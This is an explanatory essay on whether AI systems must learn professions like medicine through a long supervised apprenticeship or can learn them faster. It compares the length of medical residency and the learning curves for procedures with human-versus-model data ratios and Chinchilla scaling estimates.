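# Must AI systems learn professions such as medicine the long way, or can they learn them much faster?

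## The question, and how doctors and AI systems are trained

Doctors train for more than a decade and spend the last years treating patients while senior colleagues supervise and correct them. Some AI researchers think an AI system could become a competent physician only through a similar apprenticeship, doing real work under supervision with gradually increasing responsibility. Others think that reading, simulation, copying skills between machines or better learning methods could replace most of those years. Researchers have the same dispute about law, engineering and office work, but medicine is a good main example because its training is so long and formal.

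In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, described a version of the apprenticeship idea in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He imagined producing a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a very good and eager student that does not know much yet. Its makers would send it out to be a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error after its release. Sutskever's reason is that people work this way too. In his view, a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and relies on continual learning, which means learning on the job without losing earlier skills. He thinks the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, often taken to mean a system that can do every job a person can) has led researchers to picture a finished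 mind instead.

By contrast, the large AI laboratories mostly train skills into their models before release. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where AI models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to people with doctorates, medical degrees and other expertise to write questions and worked answers. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-like AI is not close.

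That argument is a little too simple, because a company can sell prepared skills today while it looks for the learner that would replace them. Patel himself reports a better objection, which is that building a skill in once costs less than having every copy of a model relearn it for each customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but not for the many skills specific to one company or context, which he thinks make up much of most jobs.

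The idea of educating a machine is much older than either approach. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would take about sixty programmers fifty years to write. He suggested writing a "child machine" instead and then teaching it. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child, which is more or less the assumption now in dispute. Turing also noticed that teaching only by rewards and punishments is slow, because the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as language, and today's models learn through both.

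### The stages of medical training

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a physician in the United States typically needs a bachelor's degree, then a medical degree that takes another 4 years, then 3 to 9 years of internship and residency, depending on the specialty. Residency is the supervised hospital work that follows medical school. If the bachelor's degree takes 4 years, the total is 11 to 17 years, so a student who starts college at 18 and takes no breaks finishes between 29 and 35. Sutskever's 15-year-old would need another 14 to 20 years if it learned at a human pace and followed this timetable.

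According to a 2017 article by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, medical students begin a three-part series of licensing exams in their third and fourth years and usually have to pass the first two parts before they graduate. Graduates must then continue their training in a residency to become licensed physicians, so American licensing already treats written knowledge as necessary but not sufficient.

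In the United Kingdom, students usually enter medical school straight from secondary school, without taking a separate bachelor's degree first. Becoming a general practitioner still takes roughly ten years: about five years of study, two foundation years of supervised work and at least three years of training for general practice. Most hospital specialties take longer.

### The training of a current AI model

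The AI models in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use.

The first stage is pretraining. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then slightly adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over trillions of words, the network picks up grammar, facts and much of how people reason on paper. Sutskever says the method has two strengths, which are that there is an enormous amount of such text and that nobody has to think hard about which text to choose. A model at this stage is like a medical student who has read a vast amount but has had no practice.

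Laboratories then train the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are worked examples from specialists. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis by the research organisation Forethought.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries to solve a problem, sometimes taking hundreds of thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. The training program then uses that one score to adjust how likely the model is to take each of those steps again. Sutskever points out that in the simple form of the method, the model learns nothing until it has proposed a complete solution. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. A value function gives a model similar feedback by estimating, partway through,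 how well things are going. Sutskever thinks teenagers learning to drive have a very robust value function, which lets them improve within about ten hours of practice without a teacher scoring each turn. He expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but says that anything they make possible can also be done without them, more slowly.

Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* treats reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data. The laboratory uses computing power to run many attempts by the model, lets a checker pick out the good ones, and trains the model to produce more like them. In one common method, the model attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The model must sometimes succeed from the start, or the checker finds nothing to keep, and Patel gives this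 as the reason laboratories first need so many expert demonstrations. The method also requires a way to check the attempts. An answer key is enough for a multiple-choice exam, but whether it was right to change an elderly patient's medication is not known for months, if ever.

In-context learning happens after training, while the model is in use. Someone puts new material into the session, such as a hospital's own protocol and a patient's notes, and the model works from it with no change to its weights. Forethought rates this as already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, meaning that the model needs much less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. The drawback is that the learning lasts only for the session. A resident who learns on Monday how a surgeon likes her patients prepared still knows it on Tuesday, but the model has to be given the material again.

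Sutskever thinks models have a weakness more basic than any of these mechanics. He says they generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning they do worse on cases unlike those in training. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel expects the second to have the better career. Sutskever agrees, and says current models are like the first student, only more so. If he is right, a high mark on a medical exam is much weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

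### Four meanings of "faster"

People who say that an AI system could learn medicine faster than a doctor may mean any of these:

- It needs fewer real cases, meaning fewer patients, demonstrations or supervised decisions outside a computer.
- It needs less experience in total, with simulated and generated practice included in the count.
- It needs less calendar time from the start of training to competence.
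- It costs less per competent practitioner.

These come apart easily. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in a given job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give an AI system about 300 years' worth of experience. Suppose residents did this. Four months is far less calendar time than any residency. But 300 years is as much as 33 of the longest American residencies laid end to end, or 100 of the shortest, so on the count of real cases the machine would be a dreadfully slow student. (It would also have watched those 300 years and not acted in them, which may matter a good deal.)

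Games show how far an AI system's total experience can exceed its real experience. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year of play. According to figures in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI system AlphaStar learned from roughly 18 years of human games and then played against itself for 13,300 years, so nearly all of its experience was generated. Whether generated experience should count against a learner depends on why one asks. According to a reply to the post, simulated practice is helpful and important when computing power is plentiful and data is strictly limited. But for comparing machines with brains, according to the same reply, it is still very important that the program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, even if it could have learned the rules from a hundred. Hospitals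 care mostly about making good use of limited data, because mistakes on simulated patients harm nobody.

Every doctor must complete the full training separately, and the United States had 839,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An AI laboratory trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so Patel concludes that training can be wildly inefficient and still be worth the cost. He is discussing white-collar work in general, and his argument is weaker where a model needs separate training for each hospital.

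### The argument for long training

No single author sets out the case in full, but its parts recur often enough to put them in order.

1. Expert practice needs the experience that human training supplies. Doctors become good by seeing many patients and answering for what happens to them, and no other route to the same skill is known.
2. AI systems learn less than a person from each experience. Patel puts the amount of language behind a frontier model at close to a million times what a person takes in before adulthood.
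3. Much of the skill is not in text. Practitioners have tacit knowledge, which they use but have not put into words, or cannot.
4. Simulation cannot supply the missing experience. A simulated patient responds only as its designers or its data allow.
5. Feedback from patients cannot be hurried. If a treatment shows its effect after six months, a faster computer does not bring the result forward.
6. The rest must be learned in each workplace. Patel tells of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain immune cell or merely looked like one. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model for that. Patel's response is that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

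The conclusion is that an AI system which is to practise medicine well must serve a long apprenticeship among real patients and colleagues.

Low sample efficiency means that a system needs more cases, but it doesn't by itself make learning take longer, because a thousand copies can follow a thousand patients at once. The claims about text and simulation show that a system must learn on the ward only if both are true, since a simulator could otherwise teach what the textbooks leave out. Slow feedback does set a minimum learning time, which depends on how many rounds must follow one another. If results take six months, one round takes six months however many patients the system follows, and ten rounds take five years if the system must see the results of each before changing its approach for the next.

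Refuting one premise of the argument for the long way would not be enough to show that AI systems can learn medicine much faster. A machine that learned as much from each patient as a resident does would still need as many patients as a resident. It would save time only if copies of it learned in parallel and pooled the results, or if it learned part of the job from something other than patients.

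### Who holds which view

Sutskever and Patel supply most of the material for the view that AI must learn professions the long way, but neither claims that a machine would need eleven years on the wards. Sutskever expects that in 5 to 20 years there will be a system that learns as well as a person, and thinks such systems could then learn jobs quickly and bring very rapid economic growth. Patel calls himself moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He thinks human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years. After that, he expects billions of AI copies to merge what they learn, which medical residents cannot do.

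Forethought makes the main case for the fast view, though it concedes that today's AI needs a lot of data to learn and generalises poorly. It distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. The same learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Similarly, a physicist cannot simply start work as a doctor, but can learn medicine using the same human capacity they used to learn physics. So if AI systems inside a data centre invent a much more efficient learning method, Forethought expects it to carry over to real jobs. It guesses that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year. That year would begin only after a period of very rapid AI-driven progress in AI software, and the timing of that period is uncertain. Medicine is also not clearly a competitive industry, since doctors need licences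 and residencies.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also argues against the view that AI systems must learn the long way. It attributes most of the apparent gap between people and neural networks to unfair comparisons, above all between a person with two decades of general experience and a network that starts from nothing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom the post discusses, agrees that the usual comparison about learning to drive is unfair, but still thinks the brain learns far more from its data than existing algorithms do. He nonetheless disagrees sharply with the pessimists, because he expects someone to find much better algorithms and thinks these may need very little computing power.

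Even Forethought expects AI systems to learn some skills as human apprentices do, by shadowing the person who does the job. It expects this for skills that are highly specific to one role, and it accepts that this would be slower.

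## Why medical training takes humans so long

Doctors train for 11 to 17 years, but the length of their training is evidence of how hard medicine is only to the extent that they spend that time learning it. Trainees also wait for rare cases, work for the hospital, mature and earn credentials, and they often do several of these at once. Practically every competent doctor has gone through this long training, which makes it easy to accept the premise that expert practice needs the experience it supplies.

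### What fills the years

The bachelor's degree is the easiest part of American training to discount, because British students become doctors without first earning a separate one. Some American schools have also merged college and medical school. A reader commenting on Sensible Medicine, an online medical publication, finished both in six years on a University of Michigan programme. Another, who started medical school in 1961, remembers that most doctors then entered practice after four years of medical school and one as an intern. That route now takes at least seven years. These are anecdotes, and medicine has grown a lot since 1961, so the extra two years may be well spent.

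Residency is the part that most resembles an apprenticeship, so it is worth estimating how much experience it contains. American residents may work up to 80 hours a week, a limit that became national in 2003, and the European Union has capped the week at 48 hours since 2009, according to *Impact of work hour restrictions on the operative experience*. Assuming 48 working weeks a year, a three-year residency comes to:

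- 80 × 48 × 3 = 11,520 hours at the American limit
- 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 hours at the European limit

Many American residents probably work somewhat less than the limit. *The effects of resident work hours on well-being, performance, and education* describes a 2004 trial in which interns in intensive care worked 77 to 81 hours a week on the traditional schedule and 63 on a shorter one. At 63 hours a week, three years would come to about 9,100 hours.

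Cases are harder to count, and any estimate rests on guesses. Suppose a resident looks after ten patients a day on 250 days a year. Over three years that makes 10 × 250 × 3 = 7,500 patient-days. If the average patient stays in the resident's care for four days, the resident has met 7,500 ÷ 4 = 1,875 different people. So a residency holds very roughly 2,000 to 7,500 cases, depending on whether a second day with the same patient counts as a new case. (It often should, because the second day is when the resident finds out whether the first day's plan worked.)

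On these numbers, a resident can expect to see about two patients with a condition that affects one in 1,000, and has roughly a 15% chance of seeing none. Seeing ten would take 16 years. Trainees are also getting fewer chances to learn some emergency operations, because surgeons now treat more injuries without opening the patient up. *Cause for concern*, a study of surgical training at a Canadian centre, quotes a 2016 American analysis of open operations for serious injuries. The analysis concluded that surgeons who had completed an extra trauma fellowship had only as much experience of these operations as ordinary surgical graduates had 15 years earlier.

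Much of the 11,520 hours is also spent on work the hospital needs done. Residents take histories, write notes, place orders and arrange discharges under a senior physician's supervision, and the hospital trains them in return for their labour. The Canadian gastroenterologist Grover calls this arrangement the "service-education bargain" in *I became a good doctor by doing it badly first*. A hospital that released its best residents early would lose them just as they became most useful.

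Medical trainees mostly finish on a fixed schedule. Carraccio, Lentz and Schumacher (2023) argue in *Dismantling Fixed Time, Variable Outcome Education* that trainees move on because they have served their time, and that only those with glaring deficiencies fail to graduate. The committees that decide often promote trainees on weak evidence, or even against the evidence, because a trainee who is held back has debts and may appeal, and the programme has to pay for extra teaching. Carraccio and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that some programme directors would graduate subspecialists who still need supervision for certain tasks. The standard length is therefore too long for some trainees and too short for others.

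Growing up is the hardest part of medical training to measure. One Sensible Medicine reader thinks future doctors need time to mature, but suspects that college is a wasteful way to provide it.

### Shorter degrees and shorter residencies

In the 1970s, a quarter of American medical schools offered a three-year degree. According to *Accelerated 3-Year MD Pathway Programs*, three-year graduates performed as well as four-year graduates, but most of the programmes closed when federal money ran out and worries about a shortage of doctors faded. Three-year degrees have since come back, and almost 20% of American schools that award the MD have one or are developing one, according to *Accelerated 3YMD programs*.

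*Evaluating ACGME Milestone 2.0 Performance* (Brenner, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable history, in which educators also doubted the students' competence and the students disliked the intense curriculum, but its results favour the short degree. The study followed 108 three-year graduates into 34 internal medicine residencies and compared them with 3,542 other first-year residents in the same programmes. Committees rate residents every six months on a scale from 1, the level of a new resident, to 5, with 4 as the target for graduation. After six months the three-year graduates were rated 0.08 to 0.23 points higher in five of six areas, with no significant difference in the sixth. By the end of the year the gaps had mostly shrunk, and they were 0.08 points or less when the comparison included only other American MD graduates.

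The missing year left no visible deficit, which matters more than such small advantages. The three-year graduates had chosen the fast route, though, and an earlier study found that such students tended to be older and to have worked before medical school. Many also stayed on at a hospital where they already knew people. First-year ratings can't reveal a weakness that appears later, but there is a little evidence from later on. At Texas Tech, every graduate of a three-year family medicine track passed the specialty's board exam, and a tenth became chief residents, according to *The family medicine accelerated track at Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center*.

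Brenner and colleagues suggest that four-year students may actually lose skills in their last year, which many use to explore careers and personal interests. If so, students would lose fairly little by skipping that year, and cutting it would provide little evidence about whether residency could be shorter.

The best-known attempt to change residency itself began in orthopaedic surgery at the University of Toronto in July 2009. The programme divided the training into 21 modules, taught surgical technique early, used a lot of simulation and assessed residents frequently. Residents moved on when they met a module's objectives. *Eight-year outcomes of a competency-based residency training program in orthopedic surgery* (Nousiainen, Mironova and colleagues, 2018) reports that shortening the training was not the aim, but some residents did finish sooner. Many took four years instead of the conventional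 five, and all the graduates passed their licensing exams, according to a summary in the American Thoracic Society's *What Educators Are Reading*. The programme required more of the surgeons' time, more simulation and more administration.

Other programmes have saved less time. *Approaches to the Evaluation of Competency-Based Health Professions Education Implementation* (Hall, Andriole and colleagues, 2026) describes a reform of 30 Dutch training programmes that shortened training by three months on average. In an American paediatrics pilot, most residents finished the usual 36 months of training three to six months early, according to Carraccio and colleagues. They saved 8% to 17% of the usual time, compared with 20% for a Toronto resident who finished in four years. So promoting residents when they are ready seems to shorten residency by roughly a tenth to a fifth. Residents in these programmes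 still had hospital jobs to do, and a programme designed only for learning might save more time.

We mostly don't know whether patients do equally well with doctors from these programmes. Hall and colleagues found very few studies of clinical outcomes. The closest evidence is a randomised trial in 13 Spanish intensive care units, which compared competency-based and traditional training and found no significant difference in how trainees handled five simulated emergencies.

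Limits on working hours offer another test, because they cut the hours in a residency but not the years. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* pools 25 studies of deaths within 30 days. Shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of death, but the two randomised trials showed no significant effect. According to *Overwork among resident physicians*, two large American comparisons of stricter and looser schedules also found no significant difference in patient outcomes, though they may have been too small to detect a change in mortality.

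These studies are reassuring about the patients whom residents treat today. They are much weaker evidence about learning, because a rested resident may make fewer mistakes but still learn less over the whole residency. A better test of learning would follow doctors who trained under the limits into independent practice.

### Hours of practice and level of skill

Psychologists have studied the link between practice and skill more directly in music and games. In 1993, Anders Ericsson and two colleagues reported that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with about 3,400 hours for students preparing to teach music. Ericsson called the useful kind of work deliberate practice, which means focused repetition aimed at particular weaknesses, with feedback on each attempt. Carraccio and colleagues apply the idea to doctors and argue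 that experience without reflection and feedback makes a doctor efficient but not expert. If they are right, a resident gets far fewer than 11,520 hours of deliberate practice, because routine work, such as writing a fortieth discharge letter, teaches very little.

Later work found that practice explains less than Ericsson's admirers had hoped. Brooke Macnamara and two colleagues pooled 88 studies in 2014. Deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. These percentages describe differences between people. If every surgeon completes much the same residency, hours of training can't explain why some surgeons are better than others, even if nobody could operate without those hours. The figure for professions therefore doesn't show that doctors' long training is pointless, but it does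 count against the idea that extra hours reliably make a better professional.

In chess, the hours of practice required depend heavily on the learner. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed Argentine players in 2007 and found that reaching master level had taken about 11,000 hours of practice on average. The fastest player needed about 3,000 hours and the slowest more than 23,000. Both reached the same standard in the same game, so the average reflects the players as much as it reflects chess. Even so, nobody in the sample became a master in a few hundred hours.

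Even pigeons can learn one narrow part of medicine. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, taught pigeons to sort microscope images of breast tissue into benign and malignant. A bird pecked at an image and then at a blue or yellow button, and a correct choice earned a food pellet. Each bird trained on 24 images. Over 15 days and 2,160 trials per bird, average accuracy rose from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 85%. On the first day of testing with new images, the birds scored 85%, against 87% on familiar ones. Pooling the choices of four birds gave better results than any single bird.

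So a learner can pick up at least some of a pathologist's visual skill in a few weeks, with no language and no medical school. But the task was an easy version of the job. A pathologist had chosen fairly clear examples, someone had cropped them to the relevant area, and there were only two possible answers. The birds did much worse at telling benign from malignant masses on mammograms, which radiologists also find hard. After 80 days of training, two of the four birds reached about 80% on the training images and the other two about 60%. On new images they averaged 50%, no better than guessing, because they had memorised the training images.

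### Procedures that take hundreds of cases

Experience matters in medical procedures. In a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a flexible camera through the large bowel, and a basic measure of skill is how often the camera reaches the caecum, at the far end. *An analysis of the learning curve to achieve competency at colonoscopy* (Ward, Mohammed and Walt, 2014) covers 297 British trainees who performed 36,730 colonoscopies between them. As a group, they reached a 90% success rate only after 233 procedures each. By a second statistical method, 41% of trainees were competent after 200. The paper concludes that the 200 procedures then required for certification were not an inappropriate minimum.

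*Predictive factors affecting cecal intubation failure in colonoscopy trainees* covers only four trainees. They reached the caecum within 15 minutes in 62% of their first 50 cases, and after 250 cases all four consistently did so more than 90% of the time.

Two or three hundred colonoscopies take little time to perform. Those four trainees needed about 10 minutes on average to insert the camera and 11 to withdraw it. At that pace, 233 colonoscopies take 233 × 21 ÷ 60, or about 82 hours. At a beginner's pace of about 29 minutes each, they take about 113 hours, which is less than two weeks at the American limit. Trainees spread these hours over months or years because patients arrive a few at a time and the trainees have other work. The training does not seem to depend on this spacing, since Ward and colleagues found a link between intensive training and success and suggest that programmes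 could make use of it.

The number of cases needed also varies a lot between trainees. In the conventional group of *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, a small 2026 study, the median trainee needed 114 procedures to become competent, but individuals needed from 72 to 158. A different statistical rule raised the median to 134 for the same people. Any single number set by regulation will be too high or too low for most trainees.

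Endoscopists must also learn to do more than reach the caecum. *Minimum standards for training in colorectal endoscopic mucosal resection* followed 22 advanced trainees who were learning a technique for cutting growths out of the bowel lining. Only three had reached overall competence when their training ended. Emergency treatment of bleeding in the upper gut also takes many cases to learn. According to *Learning curve of achieving competency in emergency endoscopy in upper gastrointestinal bleeding*, failures fall markedly after about nine cases, level off between 20 and 50, and then fall again, so a programme that judged competence by the first plateau would end training too early.

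### Whether judgement needs inefficient practice

Doctors who defend the long apprenticeship usually see it as a way to learn judgement more than procedures. Grover argues that his clumsy early work made him a doctor. In 2002, his supervisor let the interns take histories, work out possible diagnoses and propose plans, and stepped in only when someone was about to make a mistake that mattered. Grover fears that if AI agents do this work better than interns, hospitals will give it to the agents and the interns will never learn. One Sensible Medicine reader argues that information is the easiest part of medical education to compress, and that it is much harder to speed up learning to recognise when a case is becoming unstable or when it is too early to settle on a diagnosis.

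Grover's best evidence comes from outside medicine. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, about a thousand high-school students practised with or without an AI helper. Students with the helper scored 48% higher during practice, but once the researchers took it away, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

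This supports the claim that people learn by doing the work themselves. It doesn't show that they have to do it slowly or badly, and the result with hints suggests that they don't. Carraccio and colleagues cite similar research on trainees whose supervisors let them make mistakes they could still correct. The conversations afterwards were key to the learning. Neither Grover nor anyone else who trained the usual way can know what sort of doctor a more efficient route would have made them.

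His argument does expose a gap in the evidence for shorter training. Exam results and first-year ratings are poor measures of whether a doctor will recognise the one patient in fifty who is about to deteriorate. If the last year of a residency mainly improves that kind of judgement, most studies of shortened programmes would miss what is lost by cutting it.

### What the skill itself demands

Medical training is long partly because of institutional requirements, which include the bachelor's degree, fixed finishing dates and, for many students, the fourth year of medical school. Other delays come from human limits. Residents can wait years to see rare cases because they can work in only one hospital at a time, and people also need time to sleep and grow up. Hospital labour is harder to classify because it pays for the training and also provides much of it.

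The rest of the training seems to be necessary for the work. A doctor needs many varied cases, probably a few hundred for a procedure such as colonoscopy and some thousands for a whole specialty, with feedback good enough to correct mistakes. If Grover is right, a doctor also needs practice at making decisions when the best course is unclear. The premise holds in this weaker form. The evidence doesn't show that a person could become a good physician in two years. Even the Toronto residents who finished early had to learn surgery on real patients.

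People need a few thousand cases, but an AI system might need far fewer or far more, depending on how much it learns from each one.

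## How much less AI systems learn from each example

Researchers usually estimate how much an AI system learns from each example by comparing how many words a person and a model take in. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words by age 18, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference "close to a million fold".

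Most of his range gives a smaller number. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion. Alibaba trained its open model Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which is 180,000 times a person's share. (Patel also counts each word as one token. A token is nearer to three quarters of an English word, and correcting for that lowers every ratio by about a quarter.)

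The table shows how much the ratio changes with the assumptions. Its last two rows use Patel's estimate that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if sight and the other senses are included.

| What counts as the person's data | Amount by adulthood | Ratio at 10 trillion training tokens | Ratio at 100 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, at half Patel's rate | 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
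| Words, at Patel's rate | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Words, at twice Patel's rate | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| All the senses, low estimate | 10 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All the senses, high estimate | 100 billion | 100 | 1,000 |

Doubling or halving the rate of words makes little difference to the ratio, but counting sensory input shrinks it by a factor of 50 to 500.

All of these ratios compare how much data each learner has seen. They would measure sample efficiency only if both learners ended up equally skilled, but a frontier model and an 18-year-old have different skills. The model has read about law, chemistry and engineering in dozens of languages, which is far more than any 18-year-old knows. Even models from 2022 were better than people at guessing the next word of a text. Part of the extra data therefore gives the model extra knowledge, so the ratios overstate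 how inefficiently it learns.

By a rough estimate, a model takes in 2,500 to 25,000 times as much medical language as a doctor does in training. Suppose medical school takes 50 hours a week for 45 weeks a year, or 9,000 hours over four years. A three-year residency at the American limit on working hours adds 11,520, for a total of about 20,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, that comes to about 40 million words. If 1% of a model's training text is about medicine, which is a guess, the model reads 100 billion to 1 trillion medical tokens. The ratio is smaller than the overall ratio because medicine makes up a much larger share of the doctor's words than of the model's.

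### Evolution and the senses

One objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution had already trained the human brain for hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of that training. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes.

Patel's figure for the size of the genome is higher than it needs to be. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so two bits per letter are enough and the whole genome fits into 0.75 gigabytes. He estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That is about 17,000 synapses for each bit of the genome, so genes can't set the strength of each connection the way pretraining sets each weight.

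A small genome can still greatly affect how people learn, because a learning rule, a rough wiring plan and a few drives such as curiosity might take up very little space, just as the code for training a large model is tiny compared with the model. Patel accepts a version of this view, in which evolution probably found good settings and objectives for learning, and each person still learns the content within a lifetime. If so, evolution helps explain why people need so little data, but that doesn't reduce how much today's AI systems need. Whatever evolution found may be small enough to copy, if anyone can work out what it is.

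The objection that children also learn through their senses appears stronger when the data is counted in bytes. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a child who has been awake for 200 million seconds by age 12 has received about 300 terabytes of visual data. A model's training text of 40 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes. By this count, the child has received almost four times as much data as the model.

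Patel answers that blind and deaf people lack the abilities tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same argument. He thinks vision supplies more than 99% of what the senses send to the brain, though he says he hasn't double-checked the figure. If he is right, a child who is blind from birth receives less than 3 of the 300 terabytes, which is less than 4% of the amount of text the model gets, yet grows up just as clever.

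This reply shows that most of those bits can't be what makes people quick learners in general. Patel overstates the case when he adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no count, and a deaf child in a signing family may see about as much language as a hearing child hears. Blind people also learn about objects and space by touch, so they are quite different from a model that has only read about objects and space.

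The reply has a further limit in medicine, because someone can be brilliant without sight and still be unable to read an X-ray. Residents also learn what a very sick child looks like and how a tense abdomen feels, and the estimate of 40 million words doesn't include this.

### What people bring to a new task

Anyone who sits down to a new video game already assumes that the little figure on the screen is theirs to move, that falling is bad and that keys open doors. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such assumptions help. They took a simple platform game and made versions that each removed one kind of clue:

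- Plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects.
- Extra blocks distracted players from the things that mattered.
- Background textures hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use.
- Things with the same function looked different from one another.
- The whole game turned by 90 degrees, so that gravity pulled sideways.

Single changes to the game slowed players substantially, and masking the main clues about objects together raised the time people needed to finish from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Players then explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. The researchers also tried a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller, related game. It did about as well without the recognisable objects and usable surfaces, because it had never relied on them, but it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

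So prior knowledge made people about ten times faster at this game. It was probably worth more than that, since players of the masked game could still see, find their way around a space and expect objects to stay where they were. The experiment is a strong reason not to compare a person with a network that starts from nothing and then put the whole difference down to the learning method. (Even programs that start from nothing don't always lose. EfficientZero V2, which practises inside a model of the game that it has learned, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play.)

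However, apart from what people inherit, their prior knowledge comes from the childhood that Patel has already counted. His 200 million words include everything that taught a player what a ladder is. The objection therefore works well against comparisons on a single task, such as a game or a driving course, but much less well against the comparison of lifetimes.

### Brain size

Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain may simply be a very large network. Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters (weights). If one synapse is worth one parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses is 20 times as large as these models. That equivalence is very rough, but we can use it to calculate how much data the extra size would save.

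The calculation starts from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

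N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not completely predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to N × D, the number of parameters times the amount of training data. A model is compute-optimal if its N and D give the lowest loss possible with that much compute. We can then calculate how much data unlimited parameters would save in four steps.

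1. At the optimum, making the network 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged. This requires α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes. The smaller amount of data that gives the same loss, D′, satisfies B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

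With the original unrounded constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, an infinitely large network would need 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points and found that these constants fitted them poorly. The DeepMind team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, the reduction is 7.1 times. In both cases the network would still need about an eighth of the data, so Patel's figure of roughly ten is close enough.

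The ceiling is low because the two extra terms are about the same size at the optimum. Removing one lets the other roughly double without changing their total, and the data term doubles when the data falls by a factor of 2^(1/β). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that α and β are about equal in practice, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) uses a fit that sets them exactly equal. A 1,000-fold reduction in data would require a β of about 0.1, roughly a third of the fitted values.

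DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large network would need roughly 200 billion tokens to match it, still 1,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood. A network 20 times as large as a compute-optimal one (Patel's ratio of synapses to parameters) would need about a quarter as much data.

These numbers may be unreliable because they rest on a huge extrapolation. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original models had between 70 million and a little over 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 20 tokens for each parameter, whereas a person has one word for every 500,000 synapses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power grows between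 the models used to fit it and the models it predicts.

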